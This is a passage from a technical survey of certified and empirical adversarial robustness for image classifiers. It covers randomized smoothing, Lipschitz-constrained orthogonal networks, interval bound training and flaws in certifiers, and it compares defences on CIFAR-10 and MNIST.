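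A better denoiser can raise certified accuracy substantially. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without retraining either. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points higher than the best earlier result from any method and 30 points higher than denoised smoothing.

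Unlike diffusion purification, whose reported robustness fell sharply under better attacks, this method takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image and applies the theorem. The figure from Carlini and colleagues therefore does not depend on how well an attacker can compute gradients through the diffusion model. It does depend on the model's training data, and part of the gain over earlier methods may come from pretraining on data outside the benchmark.

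### Why the guarantee is weak against ℓ∞ attacks

Converted to the ℓ∞ norm, a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10. The table of certified accuracy above gives a rough idea of the ℓ∞ guarantee, if one picks the best σ for each budget:

| ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 radius required | Certified accuracy of the smoothed ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | between 43% and 61% |
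| 4/255 | 0.87 | between 22% and 32% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | at most 14% |

A better analysis of the same votes cannot give a larger ℓ∞ guarantee. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same votes and still fail. The corner of an ℓ∞ box of size ε is ε√d from the centre, so once ε√d exceeds R, the votes alone cannot rule out a failure at the corner. If the noise and the votes stay the same while the number of dimensions d grows, the ℓ∞ guarantee shrinks towards zero.

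Changing the shape of the noise does not help much if each pixel value still receives its own independent draw. Suppose the draws have standard deviation s, and the attacker raises every value by ε. The sum of the pixel values then rises by εd. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of s√d and, by the central limit theorem, is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each draw. A base classifier that puts its boundary at a certain value of the sum can give the correct class a share p of the votes and still change its answer under this attack, unless s is at least about

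ε√d/Φ⁻¹(p).

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and p = 0.9, the noise's standard deviation s must be about 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, s must be about 9.5.

Noise of 9.5 on a 224-pixel photograph is less severe than it looks. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image tolerates more noise, because averaging each block of 2 × 2 pixels halves the noise and keeps the content. Doubling the width and height of an image therefore allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius for the same vote. But √d doubles too, so higher resolution alone leaves the ℓ∞ guarantee unchanged. A 224-pixel photograph is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, and averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels reduces noise of 9.5 to 1.36.

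These limits apply to certificates based only on the vote under independent noise. The proofs use worst-case base classifiers that training may never produce, so they do not show that an attacker can fool smoothed classifiers in practice with small ℓ∞ changes. A certificate that also uses a known property of the base classifier could cover larger ℓ∞ changes.

### What certification costs

On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds, so the full test set took about 42 hours. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on that card. The computation has to be repeated for every new image because nothing learned about one image's vote carries over to the next.

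The safest way to reduce computation is to stop sampling early. Park et al. describe methods from 2024 that stop once the estimate is precise enough, or use fewer samples on images where the vote is clear. The final radius still comes from a confidence bound on actual votes for that image, so the methods give the same kind of guarantee. They reduce the average amount of sampling but cannot eliminate it.

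RRISE replaces the vote with a second network, the surrogate, trained to estimate the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. Its estimates may be too high, so Park and colleagues compare them with sampled votes on a held-out set of images and choose an offset large enough to cover most of the overestimates. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.93 and the offset is 0.03, the certificate uses 0.90, which gives a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of the accuracy obtained by sampling, and one pass replaced up to 10,000 passes. After about 100,000 images, the computation saved matches the computation used to prepare the surrogate.

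The guarantee is weaker than that of standard smoothing in two ways. It holds with high probability for an image drawn at random from the same source as the held-out set, while standard smoothing gives a confidence level for each image. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, whose answer is constant around a clean image, and not to the surrogate. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and the theorem does not rule out a perturbation that makes it give a wrong answer with high confidence. A user who receives images that someone may have altered would still need the smoothed classifier's vote.

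Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, deal with altered images directly. They use a check, called a proxy, that approves or rejects an answer after one pass through the network, for instance by testing whether the top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled images so that, on average, the proxy approves a changed answer for at most a chosen share of future images, even if an attacker perturbs each image within the radius. The table gives their ImageNet results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, with an allowed share of 5%.

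| Method | Images certified, right or wrong | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, with sampling when it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

The vote that picks the label uses 50 of the 51 passes. The combined method certifies slightly more images than standard smoothing because an image needs approval from only one of the two checks. However, the 5% limit is an average. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it does not hold for each image or class, so a class with many false approvals could go unnoticed among classes with few. The radius is also small, and they claim to keep much of smoothing's performance only at small radii.

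Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing treats the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise and derives an approximate distribution for the class probabilities. It then samples from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy inputs. Lin and colleagues report that this reduces the computation needed for certification by almost a factor of ten, runs up to 494 times faster on small devices, and gives stronger certificates than standard smoothing without any noise training.

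These certificates may not mean the same thing as Cohen's. The confidence bound accounts for the number of samples drawn from the approximate distribution, but not for errors in the approximation. A linear approximation is reliable for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 is much larger, with a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that their certificates are valid. However, a network trained without noise gives erratic answers on noisy images. If its certificates are larger than its votes on actual noisy images would support, they do not describe the smoothed classifier in Cohen's theorem.

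### Attempts to enlarge the radius

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes that all votes not won by the top class go to a single rival. Cohen's theorem also has a version that uses the runner-up's share q:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = 0.45, q = 0.20 and σ = 0.5, the formula using both p and q gives a radius of 0.18, whereas the simpler formula gives none because p is below 1/2. But the first formula requires valid bounds on several shares at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that earlier work had divided the allowed risk of error incorrectly between these bounds, so that work's certificates did not have the stated confidence.

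Dividing the risk equally among the classes is safe, but on ImageNet each class gets only a thousandth of it, which makes the bounds much looser. Delattre and his co-authors instead use a first sample to merge the unlikely classes into one group. They then need bounds for only a few groups, so the bounds are tighter, and the stated confidence still holds for each image.

Their second improvement uses more information about the base classifier. The worst case in the proof is a classifier that switches abruptly from one class to another at a flat boundary. If the base classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast they can change, the classifier cannot switch this abruptly and the certified radius can be larger. The guarantee then depends on having a valid bound on the constant. Delattre and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because networks trained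 with noise tend to change slowly near the data, but observing this in tests does not prove a bound, and computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard.

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report 56.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, using a network that adds random noise internally and has layers that limit how fast the output can change. This result needs caution because they state in their proof that each block can at most double the size of a change, and that a stack of these blocks can also at most double it. In general, two such blocks could quadruple a change and ten could multiply it by about a thousand, so the certificate would need a further argument to hold.

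Their comparison also lists three variants of randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 that certify between 20% and 31% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0. At this σ, standard smoothing with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence cannot certify any image beyond a radius of 0.95. A different sampling budget or kind of certificate might explain the figures, but a reader would need to know which before comparing them with the results of Cohen and his co-authors.

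## Networks designed to limit how fast their output can change

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of votes because its proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. Limiting how fast a network's scores can change makes it possible to compute a certificate from one ordinary pass through the network.

### From a margin to a safe distance

Write F(x) for the list of ten scores that the network gives to an image x. The network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm if, for any two images x and x′,

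‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂.

A perturbation δ can therefore move the list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. The attacker gains most by using all of this movement on two scores, lowering the top score by some amount a and raising the runner-up by the same amount. The movement then has length √(a² + a²) = a√2, and the margin shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times that length. So the margin can fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, and the answer cannot change as long as

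‖δ‖₂ < margin/(L√2).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the safe distance is 0.5/1.414, or 0.35. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). An image with this margin has a certificate at the first two radii but not at the third, which requires a margin of 0.60.

### Why multiplying the layers' bounds fails for ordinary networks

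The certificate requires a value for L. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that when one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers therefore gives an upper bound on the network's constant. The constant is 1 for ReLU, and for a linear layer Wx + b it is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector.

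In an ordinary network, this product is a valid bound but far too large, because it assumes that every layer receives the change it stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their constants is 100. Depth makes this worse. With 20 layers that each have a constant of 2, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

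A sharper estimate of L would not help much, because ordinary training does not push the class boundary away from the images. In the ResNet-56 that Brau and his co-authors examined, the margin for one image fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for that image could be larger.

### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is its transpose and I the identity matrix. It preserves every distance, because

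‖W(x − y)‖₂² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖₂².

Each orthogonal layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so any chain of these layers also has a constant of exactly 1. Multiplying the bounds of the linear layers therefore gives the exact constant for their product.

Limiting each spectral norm to 1 would give the same L, but the layers could then shrink many directions. If each layer shrinks a useful difference to 80%, about 1% of it remains after 20 layers, and the margins become tiny. ReLU causes a similar loss by setting negative values to zero. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values with the larger first. MaxMin turns (−3, 2) into (2, −3), which has the same length, while ReLU turns it into (0, 2), which is shorter.

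### The Cayley transform

Gradient descent changes weights freely, so a trained matrix will not normally stay orthogonal. The Cayley transform solves this by computing an orthogonal matrix from an unrestricted one:

1. Take any square matrix θ of trainable numbers.
2. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. Its transpose is −A, which makes it skew-symmetric.
3. Use W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ as the layer's weights.

The inverse in the third step always exists. If (I + A)v = 0 for some vector v, then vᵀv = −vᵀAv. The number vᵀAv equals its own transpose, vᵀAᵀv = −vᵀAv, so it is zero. Then vᵀv is zero, so v is zero.

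To check that W is orthogonal, multiply it by its transpose:

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors multiply to I − A² in either order, so they can be swapped. Each factor is then next to its own inverse, and the whole product is I.

For example, let θ have rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53°. It sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. W stays orthogonal however training changes θ. But Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, which exactly reverse some direction.

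Convolutions need an extra step because making the small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. The Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image into a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency. The designer applies the Cayley transform to each of these matrices and then applies the inverse Fourier transform to the result.

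Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a different formula in their network, BRONet:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. The matrix VᵀV is small and therefore cheaper to invert. The formula is also exact, whereas two earlier methods, SOC and LOT, rely on repeated approximations that can leave a layer's constant above 1.

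### Penalties, formulas and steps that stay orthogonal

The Cayley transform and BRONet's formula are parameterisations that keep the weights orthogonal throughout training, but every training step must compute the formula and its gradient for each layer. After training, one can usually store W and skip the formula.

An older approach adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I for each layer's weight matrix W. This is simple, but training balances the penalty against the classification loss, so the weights end up only approximately orthogonal. A valid certificate then requires an upper bound on each layer's actual spectral norm.

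Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train W directly and change the optimiser instead. An ordinary gradient step would make W no longer orthogonal. Their optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, which leaves a skew-symmetric update A, and multiplies W by the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and the new W is too. For very small updates, Hu and colleagues save computation by stopping the series after A²/2. The shortened series stretches some vectors by about two parts in ten million at the largest update for which they allow it. These errors build up over thousands of steps, so the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch.

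LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and his co-authors prove that a wrap-around convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly also changing its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, which avoids Fourier transforms.

The choice between these methods affects computation more than accuracy. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer, including one trained with a penalty, in the same network design, using the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy at 108/255 ranged only from 52.2% to 54.5%, although some versions had fewer layers because of memory limits.

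### Losses that enlarge the margin

An ordinary network can increase all its margins by scaling up its last layer, but this increases L in proportion and leaves the certificates unchanged. With L fixed at 1, training can enlarge the certificates only by increasing the margins. The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss, max(0, L√2·ε − margin), which penalises any image whose certificate is below ε.

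A smoother method subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. With an offset of 0.6, about the margin required at a radius of 108/255, scores of 1.0 for the correct class and 0.5 for the runner-up become 0.4 and 0.5 in the loss. The network classifies this image correctly, but the loss is computed as if it were misclassified, so training keeps raising its margin. The method also divides all scores by a constant called the temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

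GloRo, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, adds an eleventh class for "not certified". This class's score is the second-highest score among the original ten plus L√2·ε, so it is the highest score when the margin is too small to certify the prediction at ε. The network trains with ordinary cross-entropy on all eleven classes.

Lai and his co-authors argue that a network with a small L cannot give every image a large margin, so training should not keep enlarging margins that are already large. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting the offset. This factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the loss raised BRONet's clean accuracy from 81.0% to 81.6% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%. The benefit was clearer on ImageNet, where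 certified accuracy at that radius rose by about two points.

### Why standard attention has no such bound

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, replaces each patch's features with a weighted average over all patches. It computes the weights from products of the same features, so a change to one patch alters both the values in the average and their weights.

For example, suppose three patches have the values 0, s and −s. The output for the first patch is a weighted average of the three values, where each patch's weight is proportional to the exponential of its value times the first patch's value. Because the first value is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first value rises slightly, the average rises about (1 + 2s²)/3 times as much. That rate is 1 at s = 1, 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every input.

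Pixel values have a limited range, so a bound exists over valid images, but in this example it grows with the square of the largest feature value. One remedy is to compute the weights from squared distances between features instead of products. Brau and colleagues report that this gives a finite constant, which gets worse as the number of patches grows. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The vision transformers that lead on robust accuracy therefore have no certificate of this kind.

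### Certified accuracy of BRONet and LipNeXt

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for certificates in the ℓ2 norm.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | none | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | none | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | none | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
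| BRONet | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt matches BRONet's clean accuracy and has 3.4 points more certified accuracy at 108/255. A network four times as large has higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at 36/255, but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and his co-authors attribute the drop to robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training on 50,000 images.

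Training on generated images helps more than any change of layer, adding 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt has 5.5 points more clean accuracy than BRONet, but its certified accuracy at the two larger radii is only a little over one point higher, and it has more than seven times as many weights.

AOL, a 2022 design by Prach and Lampert, has 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 without generated images, more than either BRONet or LipNeXt in the table, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The radius chosen for training affects the balance between clean and certified accuracy. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy when trained and certified at a radius of 36/255. At a radius of 1, these fall to 41.0% and 22.4%.

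### Designs for the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 also covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255, so the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ changes of that size. Covering ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 in the same way requires a margin of about 2.46, four times the margin required for an ℓ2 certificate of 108/255. A network designed for the ℓ∞ norm avoids converting from ℓ2.

Interval bound training tracks the lowest and highest values that each unit could take under any allowed change. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1, and its two inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.3. Its lowest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. These limits become the input ranges for the next layer. If the correct class's lowest score exceeds the highest score of every other class, the image is certified.

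The ranges are often too wide because the method treats each unit's range separately. If two units both copy a pixel value that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the method gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Training minimises the loss computed from the worst-case scores within these ranges, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. Unlike the loss that PGD finds, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

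An ℓ∞-distance network replaces the weighted sum in each unit with ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between an input and the matching entry of a stored vector w, plus a constant b. If no input changes by more than ε, the unit's output changes by at most ε, and so does each output of a stack of such layers. The margin between the highest class score and the next can therefore fall by at most 2ε, so the predicted class cannot change if ε is below half the margin. Certifying 2/255 requires a margin of about 0.016, and certifying 8/255 requires about 0.063, regardless of the number of pixels. These networks are hard to train, partly because each unit's output usually depends on just one of its inputs, so the gradient reaches few weights.

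### When a certificate is false

All these proofs assume a correct value of L and exact arithmetic. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found faults in the program that issues GloRo's certificates. They trained an undefended MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network's answers and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. But a bug made the program compute a far smaller constant for the altered network.

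The program then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at least 87% of the test set had false certificates. Someone could publish such a network online, claim that it was robust, and have the program confirm the claim.

A second bug made the program certify, at any radius, any image whose scores were all equal. An attacker who knows the weights can find such images by gradient descent. The third bug was a rounding error that made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights.

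Even without bugs in the program, GloRo can certify too large a radius because it estimates spectral norms by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW so that it turns towards the direction that W stretches most. The stretch along any other direction is smaller, so the estimate approaches the true norm from below. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of 20 layers, the product of the estimates is about a third too low and the certified radius is about 50% too large.

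Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the squaring. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and the other by 1.9, power iteration started halfway between the two directions gives 1.951 and then 1.956, while Gram iteration gives 2.76, 2.32 and 2.13. Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certificate smaller, but it stays valid.

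Tobler and his co-authors built a certifier on Gram iteration and verified its code with a proof-checking tool. On a GloRo network trained for MNIST in the usual way, the verified program certified 95.74% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy differed by 0.22 points. The original program's faults therefore matter little for a network trained in good faith, but they can be disastrous if someone has tampered with the network.

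Even the verified certifier assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, but real networks round after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used PGD to search for adversarial examples within the certified radius of certified test images. On three networks, trained in the usual way, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search found none at the standard radii.

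Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the resulting amount from the scores. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. But near one million, standard 32-bit numbers are 0.06 apart, so the subtraction leaves large rounding errors in the scores. The network kept 98.33% clean accuracy and the certifier still approved 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3, but PGD refuted 24 of these certificates. On CIFAR-10, a similar change let PGD refute at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

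The remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius, and to require that much extra margin. Murray built a certifier that does this, and it rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false. The extra margin lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding errors more precisely before deployment recovered most of the loss.

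Rounding may matter more for LipNeXt, which trains with 16-bit numbers to save computation. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. BRONet trains its first layer with a penalty instead of making it orthogonal, so its certificates depend on a valid upper bound for that layer. Anyone who plans to rely on such a network can recompute upper bounds on the spectral norms of its final weights, which takes far less work than training it.

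## The defences compared at different perturbation sizes

No defence is best at every perturbation size. A larger ε weakens adversarial training, smoothing and certified network designs in different ways, and a network trained against attacks bounded in one norm may do poorly against attacks bounded in another.

In the tables below, A marks accuracy under attack (an upper bound) and C marks certified accuracy (a lower bound). The year is that of the source, and a dash means the source gives no figure for that budget. The symbols ≤ and ≥ show limits implied by a figure for a nearby budget, since accuracy can't rise as the budget grows.

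### CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes

SABR, from 2023, is a variant of interval bound training. It computes the intervals over a small box around an adversarial example instead of over all allowed perturbations, which keeps the intervals narrower.

| Defence | Source | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ResNet-50 | He and colleagues, 2025 | 94.65% | A about 1% | A under 0.5% | A under 0.5% |
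| PGD training at 2/255 | Tsipras and colleagues, 2018 | 89.64% | A 69.92% | – | – |
| PGD training at 8/255, wide ResNet | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | – | A 45.8% | A ≤ 45.8% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255, WideResNet-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | – | A 73.71% | A ≤ 73.71% |
| SABR at 2/255 | Lai and colleagues, 2025 | 79.5% | A 65.8%, C 62.6% | – | – |
| SABR at 8/255 | Lai and colleagues, 2025 | 52.0% | – | A 35.7%, C 35.3% | A ≤ 35.7% |
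| BRONet-L, designed for ℓ2 | Lai and colleagues, 2025 | 81.6% | A 68.8% | A 21.0% | A ≤ 21.0% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, designed for ℓ2 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 92.7% | C 55.8% (at 1.95/255) | – | – |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 77% | C 42% to 61% | C 0% | C 0% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1.00 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 47% | C 34% to 41% | C ≤ 14% | C ≤ 14% |

Few of these rows are directly comparable, because the networks differ in size and training data. Bartoldson's network has 366 million weights and trained on 300 million generated images. The LipNeXt in the table is even larger and also used generated images. The other defended networks trained only on CIFAR-10's own images. BRONet-L is one of these and has only 68 million weights, so the 53-point gap between it and Bartoldson's network at 8/255 is not a fair measure of the two methods.

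For SABR at 8/255, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are so close that its true robustness is known to within half a point. Plain interval training is similar, with 35.4% under attack and 35.3% certified. But both networks misclassify about half of all unperturbed images. Although the early PGD-trained network has no certified robustness, it is probably more robust than either at this perturbation size, because AutoAttack later lowered its 45.8% accuracy under attack by less than two points.

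Lai and colleagues tested the same network, BRONet-L, with both norms and both kinds of measurement, so its results help relate them. It classifies 81.6% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 68.8% at ℓ∞ 2/255, slightly higher than SABR's, but only 21.0% at 8/255, well below SABR's certified accuracy of 35.3%.

The network's accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 2/255 is lower than its certified accuracy at ℓ2 36/255. The two figures are consistent because an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.65/255. A certificate at ℓ2 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes up to 1.95/255, and 42.5% of the images have one, so the network's true robust accuracy near ℓ∞ 2/255 is between about 42% and 69%. SABR's is between 62.6% and 65.8%. Either network could be more robust, but SABR's guaranteed accuracy is much higher.

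### CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 changes

| Defence | Source | Clean | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, WideResNet-28-10 | Shirian and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | A ≤ 7% | A ≤ 7% |
| Adversarial training, mean of 20 networks | Bunzel, 2026 | 91.79% | – | A 76.36% | A ≤ 76.36% |
| PGD training at 1.25 | Tsipras and colleagues, 2018 | 75.75% | – | – | A 39.76% (at 1.25) |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 77% | C ≥ 61% | C 42% | C 0% |
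| Smoothing, σ = 0.50 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 66% | C ≥ 55% | C 43% | C 22% |
| BRONet-M, 37 million weights | Lai and colleagues, 2025 | 81.1% | A 76.1%, C 69.9% | A ≤ 62.6%, C ≤ 40.4% | – |
| BRONet-L, 68 million weights | Lai and colleagues, 2025 | 81.6% | C 70.6% | C ≤ 42.5% | – |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 81.5% | C 71.2% | C ≤ 45.9% | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, generated images | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 92.7% | C 81.7% | C ≤ 55.8% | – |

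Smoothing and Lipschitz networks do about equally well when neither uses generated images. At a radius of 0.25, smoothing certifies 61% of the images, and the smaller LipNeXt certifies 59.2% at 0.28. At 0.5, smoothing certifies 43%, while LipNeXt certifies 45.9% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42. The networks were trained on the same data but differ in size and design. LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy and needs only one pass per image, while smoothing can certify larger radii. Part of the largest LipNeXt's lead comes from generated images.

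BRONet-M classifies more images correctly under AutoAttack than it can certify, and the gap widens from 6 points at 36/255 to 14 at 72/255 and 22 at 108/255. At 108/255, it classifies 62.6% of the attacked images correctly but can certify only 40.4%. Even 62.6% is well below the 76.36% that adversarially trained networks average at the larger radius of 0.5. Some of those networks used extra data, but the difference suggests that BRONet-M would be less robust even if it could certify every image it classifies correctly under attack.

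On average, adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy under the ℓ2 budget than under the ℓ∞ budget. But the ten most robust networks in each RobustBench list have almost the same mean clean accuracy, which Bunzel gives as 93.80% for ℓ2 and 93.65% for ℓ∞.

### MNIST and the drop beyond 0.3

| Defence | Source | Clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, 2022 | 99.37% | – | A 0.01% | A ≤ 0.01% |
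| TRADES at 0.1, β = 5 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | – | A 95.65% | – | – |
| PGD training at 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 98.8% | A no lower than at 0.3 | A 89.3% | A far lower (curve only) |

All three networks were trained on MNIST digits, but the two defended ones were trained to withstand perturbations of different sizes, so their figures in the 0.1 column do not show which method is better.

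Mądry and colleagues trained their network at a perturbation budget of 0.3, then varied the attack's budget. The network's accuracy was the same or higher at smaller budgets, but it dropped sharply just above 0.3. The thresholding filters in the first layer, which filter out pixels below a certain brightness, probably explain the drop. They pass on three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different threshold, and the second layer uses only these copies.

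Suppose a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold of 0.35. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black background pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter's output stays at exactly zero. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can push every background pixel past the threshold, and the protection fails across the whole image. Training with a budget of 0.3 does little to push the thresholds much above that value.

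The output layer changed too. Mądry and colleagues found that the constants added to the ten class scores were far from equal and followed much the same pattern in two separately trained networks. They suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the network learns to predict them less readily.

Budgets this large also let an attacker remove much or all of an image's contrast. At 0.3, an attacker can raise the background to 0.3 and lower the ink to 0.7, which reduces the contrast from 1 to 0.4. At 0.4, the contrast can fall to 0.2. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. A classifier gives these identical images the same label, so its accuracy is at most the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on MNIST, where the digit 1 is the most frequent.

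Some digits become indistinguishable at smaller perturbations. Yang and colleagues found two digits from different classes that were only 0.737 apart, the closest such pair in their search, so an attacker with a budget of 0.37 can turn both into the same image. We can infer little about average accuracy at 0.4 from one such pair, but no classifier can score perfectly at that budget on a set that contains both digits.

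Certificates in the ℓ2 norm guarantee little against ℓ∞ attacks at these perturbation sizes. Tobler and colleagues certified MNIST images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, which covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.011. Covering ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 would require an ℓ2 radius of 2.8.

### How each defence weakens as the budget grows

A PGD-trained network has no built-in limit on perturbation size, but Tsipras and colleagues found that training with larger perturbations lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. One-step training also becomes less reliable at larger sizes, and the collapse that Lin describes happened at 16/255. Some of the accuracy loss at large sizes is unavoidable, since even at 8/255 some attacked images no longer match their labels.

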